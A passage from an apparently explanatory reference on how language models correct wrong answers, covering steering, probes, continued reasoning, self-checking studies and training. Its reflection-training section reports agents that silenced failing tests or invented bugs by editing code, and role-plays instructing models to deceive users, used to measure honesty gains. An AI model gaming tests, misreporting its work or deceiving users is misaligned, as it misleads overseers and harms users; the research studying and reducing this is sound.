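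A probe can detect the traces that a mistake leaves in the hidden states, but removing those traces does not necessarily fix the step that caused the mistake. Repeated edits can also disrupt the computation that would produce a right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that turning the hidden state towards the average of the successful states raised accuracy to 80% or more when done once, but accuracy fell to 6% when they did it at every token.

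Another edit that doesn't require knowing the right answer is to lower the model's confidence, which should make it check its work. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested steering along a confidence direction in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Steering one way partway through the reasoning removed about four restatements of the answer and shortened the text by about 1,300 tokens. Steering the other way added almost five restatements and up to 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little. One reason may be that in 84–89% of ordinary runs, the models proposed only one answer, however often they checked it, so further checks would mostly confirm it.

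A steered model can produce reasons for a wrong answer, so the reasons it gives for a corrected answer are not evidence that the correction was right. That evidence has to come from an independent check, such as running the code or redoing the sum with a calculator.

A less invasive option is to use the hidden states only to flag possible errors. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studied models that count objects in images and sometimes give a number that differs from the count in their hidden states. Steering along the count direction changed the answers, but the effect weakened when the steering was too strong. The researchers therefore leave the hidden states unchanged and have the model reconsider its answer when the two counts differ.

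## Correction by further reasoning, self-checking and training

A user can get a model to reconsider its answer without access to its hidden states, by letting it reason before it answers or asking it to check its answer afterwards. A developer can also train the model to give better first answers. How often these methods correct a wrong fast answer depends largely on why it was wrong.

### What reasoning repairs

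Reasoning rarely corrected EF-32B's wrong forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model's most probable answers to the 302 test questions before and after reasoning. When the early answer was wrong, the model reached the right answer after reasoning in 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%. In the other 24%, it apparently switched to a different wrong answer.

About a third of the early answers were right, so correcting 4% of the rest would add about 2.7 percentage points. But overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points, and by less on the Al Jazeera questions. Reasoning may also have changed a few right answers to wrong ones, although the two figures come from slightly different measurements.

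When the early answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates. Reasoning mostly made the leading candidate more probable, which can't help when the right answer is missing. Some sensible forecasts also turn out wrong, and more reasoning about the articles would not reveal that in advance.

On school maths problems, by contrast, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 75.9 points in the patching study by Mehrafarin and colleagues, so it corrected at least 83% of the wrong direct answers. Each problem contained all the information the model needed, and the model lacked only the intermediate steps. Written reasoning can provide those steps, but not a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the model.

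A model can also keep a wrong answer when it has everything it needs to correct it. The car-wash question requires one simple inference, but Qwen3-8B still recommended walking in most runs after reasoning at length.

### What happens after the first written answer

Reasoning models often write down an answer partway through their reasoning and then continue. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the effect of this later text. They collected 3,427 replies to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and had a language model mark every line that proposed an answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 replies. The first written answer usually follows a good deal of reasoning, so it is not a fast answer as this reference uses the term.

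When a model kept reasoning after proposing an answer, the next answer it proposed was the same over 90% of the time. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became right was usually below 2%. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes this later reasoning look less useful than it was, because most of the passages followed an answer that was already right. It is more informative to ask how many wrong first answers the model eventually corrected. Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with a small detector that stopped the reasoning at the first proposed answer, which allows a rough estimate:

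| Problems | Right, stopped at first answer | Right, full reasoning | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of wrong answers at the early stop. These values may be too high, because the detector could treat an intermediate result as an answer and stop the model too soon. Even so, continued reasoning seems to have corrected a fair proportion of the errors, especially on the easiest set.

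### "Wait" moments

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which looks like a correction. Boppana and colleagues found such passages about half as often in replies where the probe (described in the section on probes) was confident throughout as in other replies. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of the steps in the confident replies, compared with 3.3% in the others. Sudden realisations made up 0.4%, compared with 0.9%.

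To test when the model reconsiders, Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the probe's top answer changed by 20% between two steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of such a shift as at other times. But the patterns changed substantially with a different window or threshold. A "wait" is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but it doesn't reliably mark the point where the answer changes.

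A change of strategy partway through reasoning is not usually a sign of success. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and collected over a million pieces of reasoning during training. GPT-4o judged that the model had changed strategy in about 6.3% of them, and those replies were generally less accurate than the rest.

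This doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model may do it mainly on problems it is already failing. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the training had limited effect, raising the smallest model's maths score from 31% to 35%.

Prompting a model to reconsider was more successful. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the model answer once, then asked again, adding an instruction to reconsider and think step by step. They measured uncertainty by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities in the first reply. Asking the model to reconsider when uncertainty was high raised accuracy by 8.41 percentage points on MATH-500 and by less on the two kinds of puzzle. Part of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than from the added instruction.

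### Early failures of self-correction

In 2023, several studies reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of this success depended on telling the model when to stop. Earlier experiments had compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong. Without that help, accuracy fell:

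| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The gains in the last column can occur without any self-criticism. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the remaining options each time it was told its answer was wrong would fix half of its errors in two more tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

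Huang and colleagues also compared methods that generate the same number of replies. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other reached 83.0% on school maths with nine replies, while a majority vote over nine independent replies reached 88.2%. On a writing task, a clearer initial prompt did better than self-correction, and adding self-correction to the clearer prompt lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

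These models are now old, and the GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions. The comparisons are still useful for testing newer methods because a second attempt usually adds computation and new instructions as well as a self-check.

### A more recent test of self-checking

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest improvement in accuracy without outside help. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning, always choosing its most probable next token. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". After it replied, they asked for the correct answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

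The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. What it did next depended strongly on this verdict. Scaled to 1,000 wrong answers, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 320 | 680 |
| Changed on the second attempt | 310 | 184 |
| Changed to the right answer | about 100 | about 60 |

The model corrected about 16% of its errors. Rejection was a fairly reliable sign of an error, since about 84% of rejected answers were wrong. Acceptance was much less informative, because about 18% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

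The improvement may not come only from checking. Kumaran and colleagues told the model not to reason before its first answer, but its second answers were longer and often contained reasoning. They argue that the gain requires a separate evaluation, because the model would otherwise have chosen the same most probable answer again. But the second prompt was different, so ordinary reasoning could also have changed the answer. A control that let the model reason without first judging its answer would separate the effect of reasoning from that of checking.

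### Generating an answer and evaluating it

Kumaran and colleagues write that generating an answer is like recall, and evaluating it is like recognition. A person who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model has to retrieve an answer from the question alone, but once it has written the answer, it can process the two together and may detect that they don't fit.

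Some researchers call a system first-order if its confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer, which in a language model is the probability of the answer's tokens. They argue that such a system cannot detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is always the one with the highest probability. This claim is too strict, because a first-order system whose best answer has a probability of only 30% can still report that the answer is probably wrong, even though it has no better one to offer.

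The data are better evidence for a separate evaluation. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.737). A probe at the line break after the answer, where the stored assessment discussed earlier can be read, predicted rejection better still (0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis). Gemma's verdict, like its stated confidence, can therefore largely be read before anyone asks for it.

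Patching gave some evidence that the model can use this state. After the researchers disrupted the answer's tokens, restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing only the line break had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token held the same information.

### Which errors the model can fix

A model can reject a wrong answer and still not produce the right one. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the old one.

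Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which of these 856 changes would succeed. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict both predicted success at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.531. The probe at the line break reached 0.614.

That is a small advantage, and the wording of the questions and answers may explain part of it. A classifier that used only their words and lengths scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were correct. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as near chance, but it is close to the probe's score.

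The probe did much better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma evaluated wrong answers that GPT-4o had written. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a larger and more varied set of changed answers. It may also be that Gemma could already answer many of the questions in this test correctly, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions were easy for it. On the original task, the stored signal is too weak to be used alone to decide which errors are worth another attempt.

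### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

Gemma was much better at rejecting other wrong answers than its own. The researchers measured this with d′, which compares how often the model accepts right and wrong answers:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones by GPT-4o, and 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question.

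This may be because Gemma favors its own answers, but a simpler explanation is that its mistakes are the wrong answers it found most plausible, so they should be hard for it to reject whoever proposed them. A better test keeps the answer the same and changes only who seems to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, discussed earlier, did this and found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own.

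Models can also give up right answers too easily. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that performance dropped when a user challenged the model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result when the user wrote "are you sure, think again". A model that treats a challenge as evidence of a mistake will change right answers as well as wrong ones. Even a request for a review can sharply reduce accuracy, which fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

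Whether a check helps therefore depends on how accurate the model already is. If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the check repairs, and s the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · s

Suppose a check repairs 16% of errors, as in Gemma's case. If the model starts at 75.5% accuracy, the check helps as long as it spoils fewer than about 5% of the right answers. If the model starts at 95.5%, like GPT-4 on school maths, the limit is about 0.75%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

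### Training for a better first answer

Kang and colleagues found that training on long reasoning mainly improves a model's first written answer, not its ability to correct that answer. They trained two small models on six sets of solutions with the same total number of tokens in each set. Solutions in the first set stopped at the first proposed answer, those in the second set at the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the longest solutions gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

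Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models tested before and after it. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later corrections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Models didn't learn to correct their mistakes from examples of successful correction either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that corrected a mistake from 0 to 100%. In every version, the model followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4–6% of the time. These were small models with limited training, so other methods may do better.

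### Reflection training

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers describe counterfactual reflection training, an attempt to improve a model's choices by training it on what it would say about them afterwards. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change what it does when it isn't asked.

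They prepared the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. Start the model on 10,000 tasks and stop each one at a random turn. In some, the model has already done something undesirable, such as silencing a failing software test.
2. Add a question that asks for reflection, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. Give the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection that applies the relevant ones to the task.
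4. Delete the principles, and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training made only the words of the reflection more probable. It never rewarded a better action or showed the model one to copy.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one by editing the code. The model had to write a progress report. In 100 role-plays, hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win a larger fee. Another language model scored the replies from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception:

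| | Invented bugs | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, representations removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, representations removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, the Jacobian lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model replied. The researchers selected the words of this kind that had become stronger (176 for the first test and 63 for the second) and removed their directions from the hidden states. The bottom two rows of the table show the effect.

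On the invented bugs, the removal eliminated nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged, so the new representations seem to have caused the greater honesty. The role-play result is weaker evidence, since the removal also made the untrained model more deceptive. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the untrained one before the removal and still scored 0.25 lower afterward, so most of that improvement apparently depended on something else.

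The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training, which doesn't show whether ordinary training on the same principles would have worked as well. They also don't know how broadly the method generalises. The method changed which considerations were active when the model chose what to do, and there is no reason to expect it to supply missing facts or the steps of a calculation.

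### Choosing what to do with a question

Before choosing a method, test it on questions with known answers that resemble the ones you expect. Record the accuracy when the model answers at once (P₀) and when it uses method k, such as reasoning, a check or a search (Pₖ). If a right answer is worth V and the method costs Cₖ per question, it pays off when

V · (Pₖ − P₀) > Cₖ

At the price assumed earlier for early exit, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost 2 cents. For EF-32B, which gained 1.9 points, reasoning is worth that cost only if a right forecast is worth more than about $1.05. For Llama, which gained 75.9 points on school maths, a right answer has to be worth only more than about 2.6 cents.

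For an individual question, the choice then depends on what the model lacks:

| What you find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Forced answers mostly agree, and reasoning adds little on similar questions | Answer at once |
| The prompt contains everything needed, but the answer takes several steps | Reason longer |
| The answer is easier to verify than to find | Ask for a check |
| The answer depends on a fact the model probably doesn't have | Seek outside evidence |

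When a model's forced answers agree, reasoning is unlikely to change the result, but the result may still be wrong. EF-32B was right on only 54% of the questions where its forced answers varied least. If the stakes are high, such an answer still needs a check or a source.

As with steered answers, the best checks don't depend on the model's opinion. If the model has to do the checking, a reasonable approach is to ask in neutral words, present the answer as someone else's proposal, and keep the original answer unless the check identifies a specific mistake. None of the studies described here tested this combination, but each part addresses a weakness they found.

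Searching for outside evidence is most promising when the model's probability is spread over many answers and reasoning doesn't help. The smaller forecasting model, EF-8B, was far more accurate when its articles mentioned the answer. Searching might not close the whole gap, though, because those questions may also be easier in other ways. If the model rejects its own answer, searching is also safer than accepting its next guess, because only about a third of Gemma's revisions were right.
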